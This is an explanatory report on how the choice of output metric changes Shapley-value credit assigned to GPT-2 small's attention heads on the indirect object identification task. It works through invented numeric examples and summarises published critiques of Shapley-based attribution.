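# How the choice of output metric shapes Shapley credit for language model components

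## Scoring a model with some of its parts switched off

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and economists have since used it to split profits and costs and to measure voting power. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to language models. The players are internal parts of the model, the total is the model's score on a task, and each part's share is used to measure its contribution.

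A researcher finds the shares by running the model many times with different sets of parts switched off and scoring the output of each run. A language model outputs a list of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, but the Shapley formula uses a single number per run. An output metric turns the list into that number. Several metrics are common, and they can give the same part of a model quite different shares.

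### From components to probabilities

GPT-2 small is an open transformer model from 2019 that researchers still use for this kind of work. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Heads move information from one token's position in the text to another, while the MLP processes the information at each position separately. In this report, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can switch off separately, such as a head, an MLP or one neuron.

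Components pass information to each other through the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum of the token's initial vector, called its embedding, and the outputs of all the layers so far. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream.

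After the last layer, the model applies layer normalization, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its overall size and applies a learned linear adjustment. A matrix W, the unembedding, then converts the result into one raw score per token, the logit:

z = W · LN(x₀ + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs)

Here x₀ is the embedding and LN the normalization. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

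p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum inside the brackets makes it natural to ask how much each component contributed, but the components still depend on one another. A head in layer 9 takes as input a stream that already contains the output of layer 7, so switching off a layer 7 head also changes the layer 9 head's output.

### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on component credit comes from one small task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John, the name that appears twice, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object; hence the name indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Four of the groups matter most for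 questions of credit. (In the head numbers, the layer comes first and both counts start from zero.)

- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the indirect object's name and copy it to the output, which raises its logit.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated subject, and so towards the right name.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the right name's logit.
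- Backup name movers, eight heads in layers 9 to 11, take over the copying when the regular name movers are switched off.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly. When they switched off all three name movers at once, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

### Ablation and coalitions

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative while the rest of the model still runs. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a set of prompts, or its output on another prompt.

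Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and suspected that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each ablated component's output with its average over prompts that had the same sentence template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have removed too little, because it would still contain the information that one name occurs twice. Using three different names removes that information while preserving the grammar.

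The rest of this report uses mean ablation on three-name prompts, except where a cited experiment used something else. Other methods are also defensible. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer to insert activations from a single altered prompt, which lets the researcher control exactly what information changes. Changing the replacement would also change the credits, so comparing metrics requires one fixed method.

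Suppose a researcher studies n components. A coalition S is the set of components left working while the others among the n are ablated; parts of the model outside the n run as usual. Each coalition produces its own logits, z(S), and the metric m turns these into the coalition score:

v(S) = m(z(S))

Game theorists call v the characteristic function. The model, the prompt and the ablation method determine z(S), and the researcher picks the metric m. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign credit to a model's inputs, describe the choice of v as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based work. They mainly mean the choice of what should replace an absent input, but choosing v also includes choosing m.

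The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in score from adding i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

With n components there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so scoring all of them is feasible only when n is small. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, covered all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 small heads on the IOI task. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single head's effect among its query, key and value channels, which gives three players and eight coalitions. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, treated all 144 heads of a multilingual model as players and had to sample from about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions.

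### The Shapley value

Start with all n components ablated and switch them on one at a time, in random order. Each component changes the score by some amount at the moment it comes on. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders, or, as Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put it, the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Grouping together the orders in which the same components come before i gives the usual formula:

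φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, write the weight of each coalition as 1/(nC), where C is the number of coalitions of the same size that do not contain i. Every coalition size therefore gets the same total weight, 1/n, so a head's effect in a model with nearly all other components ablated counts as much as its effect in a nearly intact model.

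Held and Yang wanted to find harmful attention heads to remove from a working model, so they stopped each sampled removal order once fewer than half of the heads remained. Their estimates therefore give more weight to a head's effect in a nearly intact model than the exact Shapley value does.

The case for the formula rests on four axioms. As Liu and colleagues state them, for any scores v and w on the same components:

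- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all n components and ∅ the empty coalition. (Within any one order, the successive changes cover the whole distance between these two scores.)
- Symmetry: two components with the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither get the same value.
- Null player: a component that never changes the score gets zero.
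- Linearity: φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w) for any numbers a and b.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, the original list had only three because Shapley's version of the efficiency axiom also covered the null player.

All four axioms apply to a score v that the researcher has already chosen. Linearity means that multiplying the score by a constant multiplies the credits by the same constant, and adding two scores adds their credits. It provides no rule for how the credits change when the score passes through a nonlinear function such as softmax.

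### Four metrics on the same runs

Let c be the correct token and w a chosen wrong one, "Mary" and "John" in the example. For a single prompt the common metrics are these functions of the logits:

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | z_c − z_w |
| Probability | p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) |
| Log probability | log p(c) = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j) |
| Accuracy | 1 if z_c is the largest logit, otherwise 0 |

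All logarithms are natural. Loss is minus the log probability, so by linearity the two metrics give the same credits with opposite signs. A helpful component gets a positive credit in log probability and a negative one in loss. Aghilar and colleagues avoid the negative sign by defining a component's gain as the fall in loss when it is added. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any of the metrics in the table.

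Researchers usually average the metric over many prompts. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for the intact GPT-2 small and a mean probability of 49% for the right name. The right name's logit was above the wrong name's on 99.3% of prompts. This last figure is a lenient measure of accuracy, because it compares the right name with only one other token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task. The most likely reason for the gap is that the paper uses a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as correct only if the right name's logit is higher than every other token's, as in the table above.

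An invented example with two components shows what the choice of metric does to the credits. Let A be a name mover and B an S-inhibition head, and let the vocabulary have only three tokens: "Mary", "John" and "the". On its own, A raises the logit of "Mary" by 2. B on its own lowers the logit of "John" by 1, acting through other heads that stay on throughout. With both working, A copies "Mary" more strongly. Four forward passes, one for each coalition, give the following:

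| Working | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.212 | −1.551 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | −1.408 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.867 | −0.143 | 1 |

Two components, A and B, can be switched on in two orders. With the logit difference as the metric, switching on A first raises the score from 0 to 2, a contribution of 2. Switching on A after B raises the score from 1 to 4, a contribution of 3. A's Shapley value is the average, 2.5. B contributes 1 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The two values add up to 4, the full score minus the fully ablated score.

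The same arithmetic on the other columns needs no further runs of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about patching experiments in general: a metric costs little next to the forward pass, so they advise computing many and looking at all of them. Here are the credits under each:

| Metric | Credit to A | Credit to B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.5 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
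| Probability | 0.538 | 0.117 | 17.9% |
| Log probability | 1.204 | 0.204 | 14.5% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Every row uses the same model, prompt and ablations, but each metric defines its own game, with its own marginal contributions and total to divide. B's share of the credit falls from more than a third under one metric to zero under another. Even accuracy can define two different games, depending on what counts as success. Under the lenient definition, "Mary" only has to score higher than "John", and a tie is a failure. Either component alone is then enough to succeed, so A and B get one half each.

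## What it means that the credits add up

In the two-component example, the credits to A and B add up to the full score minus the fully ablated score under all four metrics. Shapley credits always have this total, called the efficiency sum, whatever the coalition scores are, even when the model's components depend heavily on one another. The total is therefore not evidence that the model builds its score by adding a separate contribution from each component.

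### Why the sum always comes out right

Choose any order for switching on the n components, and let Sₖ be the coalition of the first k. S₀ is then the empty coalition and Sₙ the full set N. The marginal contributions along this order are the terms in brackets:

[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)] = v(N) − v(∅)

When the credits from one order are added, each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the last score minus the first. This is a telescoping sum, and its total is the same for every order. Each component's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders, so the Shapley values add up to that total too. In the logit difference example, the two orders give 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, which both equal 4.

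The credits still add up if the orders have unequal weights. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, sketch the same proof for orders with any probabilities. A researcher who always switched components on from the first layer to the last could get quite different credits, but their sum would be the same.

Nothing in the proof depends on the model. If a researcher filled in the 2ⁿ coalition scores with random numbers, the credits would still add up. An additive score has to meet a much stronger condition:

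v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of aᵢ over the components i in S

Here aᵢ is a fixed amount that component i adds regardless of which other components are working. For ten heads, additivity means that 11 numbers determine all 1,024 coalition scores, while the efficiency sum involves only two of those scores. Sarpong and Commey point out that for a related method, Integrated Gradients, the claim that credits sum to the total is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about any dataset or architecture.

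The sum is still useful for catching errors. If exact credits fail to add up, either the code has a bug or some coalition's score changed between uses. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies the second problem. Its players are pieces of a prompt, and its score comes from text that the model samples at random, so two runs of the same coalition can give different scores. The formula adds each coalition's score in some places and subtracts it in others, and these terms no longer cancel if the program samples new text each time. Suppose that the true total for two players is 1, and that the score for A alone is 0.5 when calculating A's credit but 0.6 when calculating B's. With the other scores unchanged, the credits add up to 0.95.

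Storing each coalition's first output and reusing it restores the guarantee that the credits add up exactly, and reduces the number of model calls from roughly n·2ⁿ to 2ⁿ. Averaging several fresh samples at each use makes the credits more stable but doesn't restore the exact sum. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored outputs can make the model seem less random than it is in use.

Metrics computed directly from logits avoid the problem as long as the prompt and the ablation stay fixed. The problem would return if the score depended on sampled text, or if each run took its replacement activations from a new random prompt.

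### Three games with the same credits

Here are three invented games with two components each. In the first, the components contribute separately. In the second, the model needs both to succeed, and in the third, either one is enough.

| Game | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Credit to A | Credit to B | Loss from removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
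| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the additive game, a component adds 0.5 whether it comes first or last. When both components are needed, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes last. When either suffices, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes last. The average is 0.5 in all three games, but removing one component from the full model lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 in the first game, from 1 to 0 in the second, and not at all in the third.

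Many other games would fit the same credits. For two components, the formula reduces to

φ_A = ½[v({A, B}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A}) − v({B})]

so raising the scores of A alone and B alone by the same amount changes neither credit.

One remedy is to report the first and last contributions alongside the Shapley value. Mohammadi (2026) does this in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* for the words of a prompt that asks a language model to choose between two flights. If the words did not interact, all three numbers would agree. Removing a single price or travel time from the complete question changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value also averages over versions of the prompt with few other words, where a lone price means little.

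Removal effects can't simply replace Shapley values, though, because they need not add up to the total. Naudot and colleagues show this with the both-needed game, where each player's removal effect is 1 but the total is also 1. When either component is enough on its own, both removal effects are zero, so a researcher who looked only at removal effects would miss both components. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small partly fit this second case, because switching off all three name movers barely lowers the logit difference.

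### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

The difference between the three games lies in their interactions, which Harsanyi dividends make explicit. The economist John Harsanyi introduced these quantities in 1963. A coalition's dividend is the part of its score that its smaller subsets don't account for:

d(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set. For a single component, the dividend is v({A}) − v(∅), its effect when working alone. For a pair it is

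d({A, B}) = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

which is the interaction between A and B. The dividend of three components is whatever remains after the effects of the single components and the pairs. Adding up the dividends of all subsets of S gives back v(S), so the full list of dividends contains exactly the same information as the full list of scores. The score is additive when every dividend for two or more components is zero.

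The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members:

φᵢ = Σ_S d(S) / |S|, over all coalitions S that contain i

Applied to the three games and to the earlier example of a name mover (A) and an S-inhibition head (B), this gives:

| Game | A's dividend | B's dividend | Pair's dividend | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
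| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two heads, logit difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Two heads, probability | 0.453 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.538 | 0.117 |

The interaction supplies a third of B's credit under the logit difference and almost three quarters of it under probability. The credits alone don't show these proportions. When the metric is a curved function of the logits, some of an interaction can come from the metric itself.

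The equal split is open to dispute. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), which uses Harsanyi dividends to analyze how a network's inputs combine, takes the equal split as proof that the Shapley value assigns credit fairly. Il Idrissi and colleagues find it unclear what the equal split means for explaining a machine learning model. They point out that dividing each dividend among its members with any nonnegative weights that add up to 1 also satisfies efficiency. For example, giving the two heads' whole interaction to A would change the logit difference credits to 3 and 1, which still add up to 4. An equal split may be a reasonable convention when there are no grounds for preferring one member, but the researcher has not measured it in the network.

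### Credits of zero

A component can change the score and still get zero credit, so the converse of the null player axiom is false. Suppose the score is 1 when only A or only B is present, and 0 when both or neither are. Adding either component raises the score by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present, so both credits are zero.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), give an invented admissions rule with exactly these scores, in which the players are an applicant's gender and choice of department. The rule admits or rejects people according to the combination of the two, yet for one applicant both credits are zero. They also found near-cancellation in a model trained on real data. A small decision tree predicted whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour of the day. For one reading, the predicted probability under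 each coalition was:

| Known to the model | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 |
| Light only | 0.40 |
| Hour only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Learning the light level raises the probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The average, −0.04, makes light look almost irrelevant.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that there are models and inputs for which exact Shapley values give a relevant feature zero credit and an irrelevant feature some credit. Roughly, a feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. One possible reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so their disagreement isn't evidence against either. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), rejects this reply, arguing that it is hard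 to see what the credits could then mean without misleading people. That objection seems too strong for component credits. A component's credit is its average effect over coalitions, which is a clear quantity and misleads only if someone reads it as a test of whether the component matters.

### "This head accounts for 30% of the behavior"

Percentages make credits easy to compare, but they can mislead when some credits are negative. Suppose three heads have credits of 3, 2 and −1 in logit difference, for a total of 4. Their shares are 75%, 50% and −25%, so the first two heads together seem to account for 125% of the behavior. Negative credits are not rare, since GPT-2 small has heads that lower the correct name's logit. If the third credit were −4.9, the total would be only 0.1, and the first head's share would rise to 3,000% even though its own credit had not changed.

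Mohammadi avoids negative shares by dividing each credit's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values. The three heads then get 50%, 33% and 17%. These shares always lie between 0 and 100%, but they are no longer parts of the total change in the score. They also depend on how the researcher groups the players. In an additive model, treating the second and third heads as one player would give that player a credit of 2 − 1 = 1, and the first head's share would rise from 50% to 75%.

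The flight experiment shows why a share is hard to interpret without a list of the players. For one model, Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit by this measure, compared with the 8.2% they would have received if all 49 players in the prompt had been given equal credit. For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share over sixteen versions of the question was 19.1%. It ranged from 16.4% to 24.6% when Mohammadi changed what stood in for missing words or measured the answer as a probability or log probability instead of log-odds.

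A low share doesn't mean a small effect, either. In the same experiments, a sentence saying only that the respondent was a consumer lowered one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half, yet it received about 1% of the credit. The three two-component games show the same problem, since removing a head with a 50% share might lower the model's score by anything from nothing to the entire score.

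The percentage is a share of the gap between the full and fully ablated scores, and the ablated score need not be zero. In the two-head example, the probability of "Mary" is 0.212 with both heads ablated and 0.867 with both working, so the credits divide only the difference, 0.655. The units and the shares also change with the metric, as B's share did in that example. A more exact report would read, "Relative to mean ablation, and averaged over all orders, this head raises the logit difference by 1.2 out of a total change of 4."

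### When the network itself does the adding

Direct logit attribution also gives credits that add up, but for a different reason. It starts from the final residual stream, which really is a sum of the embedding and the component outputs. If the researcher holds the size that layer normalization divides by fixed at its value in the full run, the remaining steps are linear, and the logit difference becomes

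z_c − z_w = u · x₀ + Σᵢ u · oᵢ + constant

Here oᵢ is the output of component i at the final token position, and u is a fixed vector that combines the normalization with the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. Each term u · oᵢ is component i's direct contribution. One run of the model gives all of these contributions, without ablation or averaging over orders.

The network actually performs this addition, but the sum covers only the last step of the calculation. An S-inhibition head, for instance, works mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and direct logit attribution credits the resulting increase to the name movers. The terms also don't predict the effect of ablation, because removing an early head changes the outputs of later ones and the size used in the normalization.

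*Circuit Fingerprints* uses both kinds of sum. It first compares each component's output on two contrasting prompts and measures how much of the change lies along a direction that separates the two possible answers. These measurements add up across components because the residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, although the method ignores layer normalization.

It then uses Shapley values to divide each attention head's measurement among the head's query, key and value channels. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what information it passes on. Each channel takes its activations from either the original prompt or the contrasting one. The query's credit, where S_QK is the score with the query and key taken from the original prompt, is

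φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

Telescoping alone guarantees that the three credits add up to S_QKV − S_∅. The head multiplies queries by keys, passes the results through a softmax, and uses the output to weight the values, so it never adds the channels together.

The credits can still be informative. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the query channel dominated in name movers and the key channel in S-inhibition heads. Harsanyi dividends help to interpret such a difference. The Shapley value divides the interaction between query and key equally, and also the interaction among all three channels, so these cancel when one subtracts the key's credit from the query's:

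φ_Q − φ_K = d(Q) − d(K) + ½[d(QV) − d(KV)]

If only the combination of query and key mattered in a head, the two would therefore receive equal credit. If one receives more, the difference must come from their individual effects or from their interactions with the value channel.

### Are Shapley values poor explanations?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the Shapley value is a poor general measure of importance. They discuss credit for a model's inputs, but several of their objections also apply to internal components.

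Their main mathematical objection concerns models that are not additive. Suppose a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. Replacing any input with its average makes the expected output zero, so only the complete coalition has a nonzero score, as in the both-needed game, and every input gets the same credit. If the inputs are 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, even though one is 10,000 times as large as the other.

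Another objection is that credits depend on which players the researcher includes. If A and B are both needed, each gets 0.5. If the researcher adds C, an exact substitute for B, the model needs A and at least one of B and C. A's credit then rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. A study of name movers that leaves out their backups could similarly distort the credits, including those of heads that have no backup.

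The same scores fit an example that Kumar and colleagues borrow from the philosophy of explanation. Beetles grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. They argue that dividing the result among all three conflicts with this way of explaining. The Shapley value does rank the temperature first, with 2/3 of the credit. But a reader can't tell from that number that the temperature is necessary, which is the fact people care about.

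Some of their criticism matters less for components, because a researcher who ablates heads decides directly which ones are working. Much of that criticism concerns statistically related inputs, such as two columns of data that always match, and whether knowing one should count as knowing the other. The related worry about unfamiliar inputs still applies in full, because the Shapley value averages over all coalitions, and most of them put the network into states it never encountered in training.

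In reply to doubts about the standard axioms, Il Idrissi and colleagues agree that they do little to justify Shapley values as explanations, since the axioms govern only how to summarize the coalition scores. They consider efficiency the essential property because it connects the credits to a quantity that the researcher chose to study. On this view, the choice of score matters most, and no method of dividing credit can make up for a bad one. This argument supports the sum as bookkeeping but does not answer the critics' point about interactions.

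*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) proposes giving interacting players a joint credit. Consider the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent inputs that average zero. When all three inputs equal 1, both models output 3 and every input gets a credit of 1. In the second model, however, a small increase in x₂ changes the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁. Shapley Sets would give 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair x₂ and x₃, without dividing the 2 between them. The method finds the groups by testing whether sets of players interact by more than a chosen threshold. It might help less in a transformer, where later components respond to earlier ones and a strict threshold could put nearly every component into one group.

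*Shapley Residuals* uses the same pair of models but keeps the individual credits and adds a residual to each as a warning. The method represents every coalition as a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Each edge connects two coalitions that differ by one component and carries the change in score from adding that component. To find component i's residual, the method keeps the values on i's edges and sets the rest to zero. It then uses least squares to find corner scores whose differences along the edges best match these values. The fitted score of the full coalition minus that of the empty one is i's Shapley value, and the mismatch left on the edges is i's residual.

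A component's residual is zero exactly when the component adds the same amount to every coalition. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residual is zero for x₁ and nonzero for x₂ and x₃. Among the three two-component games, the residual has length 0 in the additive game and 0.5 in both the "both needed" and "either suffices" games, so its length can't distinguish the last two. Telling them apart requires the signs of the residual's entries or, more simply, the sign of the interaction.

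The exact calculation requires the score of every coalition, which in 2021 limited it to about 20 or 30 players, far fewer than the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Kumar and colleagues had not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions about models. A nonzero residual also does not show where the interaction comes from, since a curved metric can produce one even when the components' effects on the logits add.

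## How a curved metric creates interactions in an additive model

In the earlier two-head example, a name mover and an S-inhibition head had an interaction of 1 in logit difference and 0.169 in probability. Those heads affected each other inside the model, so the probability figure combines their own interaction with the effect of the softmax. The softmax's effect is easier to see in a model whose heads do not interact.

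From here on, d(S) means the logit difference when only coalition S works (the letter stood for Harsanyi dividends above). Assume that it is exactly additive, an idealization that tests on real circuits can check:

d(S) = d₀ + the sum of aᵢ over the components i in S

Here d₀ is the logit difference with every component ablated, and aᵢ is the amount that component i always adds. Assume also that the model has only two possible answers. The probability of the right one then depends on the logit difference alone, through the logistic function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Every metric in use becomes some function g of the logit difference:

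v(S) = g(d(S))

For the logit difference, g(d) = d. For probability, g(d) = σ(d); for log probability, g(d) = log σ(d); and for accuracy, g(d) steps from 0 to 1 as d rises above zero. In a model with a full vocabulary, the log-odds of the right token, log[p / (1 − p)], would have to replace d in the formulas for probability and log probability.

### Two heads that do not interact

Suppose the ablated model has a logit difference of −2. Head A adds 4 to it and head B adds 1, whether or not the other head is ablated.

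| Working | Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 1 |
| B only | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 0.953 | −0.049 | 1 |

These scores give the following credits:

| Metric | Credit to A | Credit to B | Efficiency sum | A's credit divided by B's | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
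| Logit difference | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.723 | 0.111 | 0.833 | 6.5 | −0.078 |
| Log probability | 1.632 | 0.446 | 2.078 | 3.7 | −0.735 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |

Each efficiency sum equals the bottom row of the first table minus its top row, apart from rounding, but the ratio of A's credit to B's depends on the metric. A gets four times as much credit as B in logit difference, six and a half times as much in probability, and all of the credit in accuracy.

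B adds exactly 1 to the logit difference whether it comes first or after A, and neither head depends on the other. But B adds 0.150 to the probability when it comes first and 0.072 when it comes after A, so a researcher who saw only the probabilities might think the two heads partly duplicate each other's work.

### The interaction as a second difference

Write a and b for the amounts that the two heads add. Their interaction is

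[g(d₀ + a + b) − g(d₀ + a)] − [g(d₀ + b) − g(d₀)]

Both brackets measure how much the score changes when the logit difference moves by b, but the left one starts from d₀ + a and the right one from d₀. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, which is called a second difference. If g is a straight line, the two changes are equal and the interaction is zero. If g curves upward and both heads help, the step from d₀ + a raises the score more, so the interaction is positive and the heads seem to cooperate. If g curves downward and both heads help, that step raises the score less, so the interaction is negative and the heads seem redundant.

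For a smooth g, calculus expresses the same fact in terms of the second derivative g″, which measures curvature:

interaction = ∫₀ᵃ ∫₀ᵇ g″(d₀ + s + t) dt ds

The signs reverse when one head helps and the other hurts. If a name mover and a negative name mover had additive effects on the logits, their interaction would be positive wherever the metric curves downward.

The logistic curve bends upward below d = 0 and downward above it, so the sign of the interaction depends on the starting point. The interaction between heads A and B, measured in probability, is +0.146 at d₀ = −6 and −0.220 at d₀ = 0. It is zero at d₀ = −2.5, where the effects of the upward and downward bends cancel. Log probability bends downward everywhere because its second derivative, −p(1 − p), is always negative, so two independent helpful heads look redundant from any starting point.

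Accuracy is a step function rather than a smooth curve, but its second difference still gives the interaction. If d₀ is −4.5, the model needs both A and B to get above zero, and the interaction is +1. If d₀ is −0.5, either head is enough, and the interaction is −1. The same two independent heads can therefore produce the "both needed" game or the "either suffices" game, depending on d₀.

Interactions among larger groups depend on higher-order differences of the metric. Suppose three identical heads each add 2 to the logit difference, starting from d₀ = −3. In probability, each head alone adds 0.222, each pair has an interaction of +0.241, and the Harsanyi dividend of all three is −0.481. Someone might conclude from these numbers that pairs of heads cooperate and that the three together interfere, although each head always adds 2 to the logit difference.

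Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *TPA*, while building a detector for hallucinations in language models that answer from retrieved documents. Their method reads a next-token probability off the residual stream before and after each attention block or MLP and counts the change as that part's contribution. These changes telescope, so they sum to the total change in probability. The heads inside a block work in parallel, and their output vectors sum exactly to the block's output. But the probability changes from probing each head separately do not sum to the block's change, because softmax is nonlinear. For A and B, the separate changes total about 0.91, while the two heads together raise the probability by only 0.83. The interaction is the joint change minus that total, or about −0.08.

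The TPA method avoids this problem by dividing the block's change in proportion to exp(Δz), where Δz is a head's direct contribution to the target token's logit. The shares then add up, but they aren't proportional to the logit contributions themselves. Contributions of 4 and 1, for example, would get shares of 95% and 5%. And since exp(Δz) is always positive, a head that lowers the token's logit still gets credit for raising the token's probability whenever the whole block raises it.

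### Why the ratios change

When component i joins coalition S, the score changes by aᵢ times the average slope of g between d(S) and d(S) + aᵢ. The component's Shapley value is therefore aᵢ times an average of these slopes over the possible coalitions, and the slopes can be quite different for two components.

When the metric is probability, A's Shapley credit is 0.181 per unit of logit difference and B's is 0.111. A gets more per unit because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, and A moves the logit difference across zero whether it is added first (from −2 to 2) or second (from −1 to 3). B moves it from −2 to −1 or from 2 to 3, where the curve is flatter.

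The log probability curve has a slope close to 1 when the right answer is very unlikely, and it flattens as the answer becomes certain. B's step from −2 to −1 is on the steep part of the curve. Averaged over both orders, B gets 0.446 of credit per unit of logit difference and A gets 0.408, so B's share of the total rises slightly, from 20% in logit difference to 21.5% in log probability.

The slopes also limit the size of the credits. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds ¼, so a head that adds 1 to the logit difference can get at most 0.25 of credit in probability. The slope of log σ is always below 1, so credits in log probability are always smaller in size than those in logit difference.

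The ratio between two components' credits can differ from their ratio in logit difference even when the metric creates no interaction. At d₀ = −2.5, A and B don't interact in probability, but their credits are 0.742 and 0.107, a ratio of about seven to one instead of four to one. An interaction can also leave the ratio unchanged. If d₀ were 0 and the metric were the square of the logit difference, the four scores would be 0, 16, 1 and 25. The interaction would be 8, but the credits would be 20 and 5, still four to one.

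The probability credits are still correct. In probability, a head achieves less once another has made the right answer likely, and a researcher who cares about how often the model answers correctly may want the credits to reflect that. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a documentation page for a software library that calculates Shapley credits, treats the choice of metric as a matter of purpose. Log-odds measure evidence, and going from 98% to 99.99% takes 5.3 units of log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% takes only 0.4. In probability, the step from 50% to 60% is five times as large as the other. But an interaction in probability does not show how the heads work together.

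### What every increasing metric preserves

If d is additive and g is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher logit difference always gets a higher score, the credits still keep their signs and their order.

Each component's credit has the same sign as its aᵢ. If aᵢ is positive, adding component i to any coalition raises d, and therefore g(d), so all of the component's marginal contributions are positive, and so is their average. Similarly, a negative aᵢ gives a negative credit, and an aᵢ of zero gives a credit of zero. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a general form of this property as the monotonicity axiom, under which a player that never lowers the score gets at least zero, and one that never raises it gets at most zero. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom for any game, additive or not.

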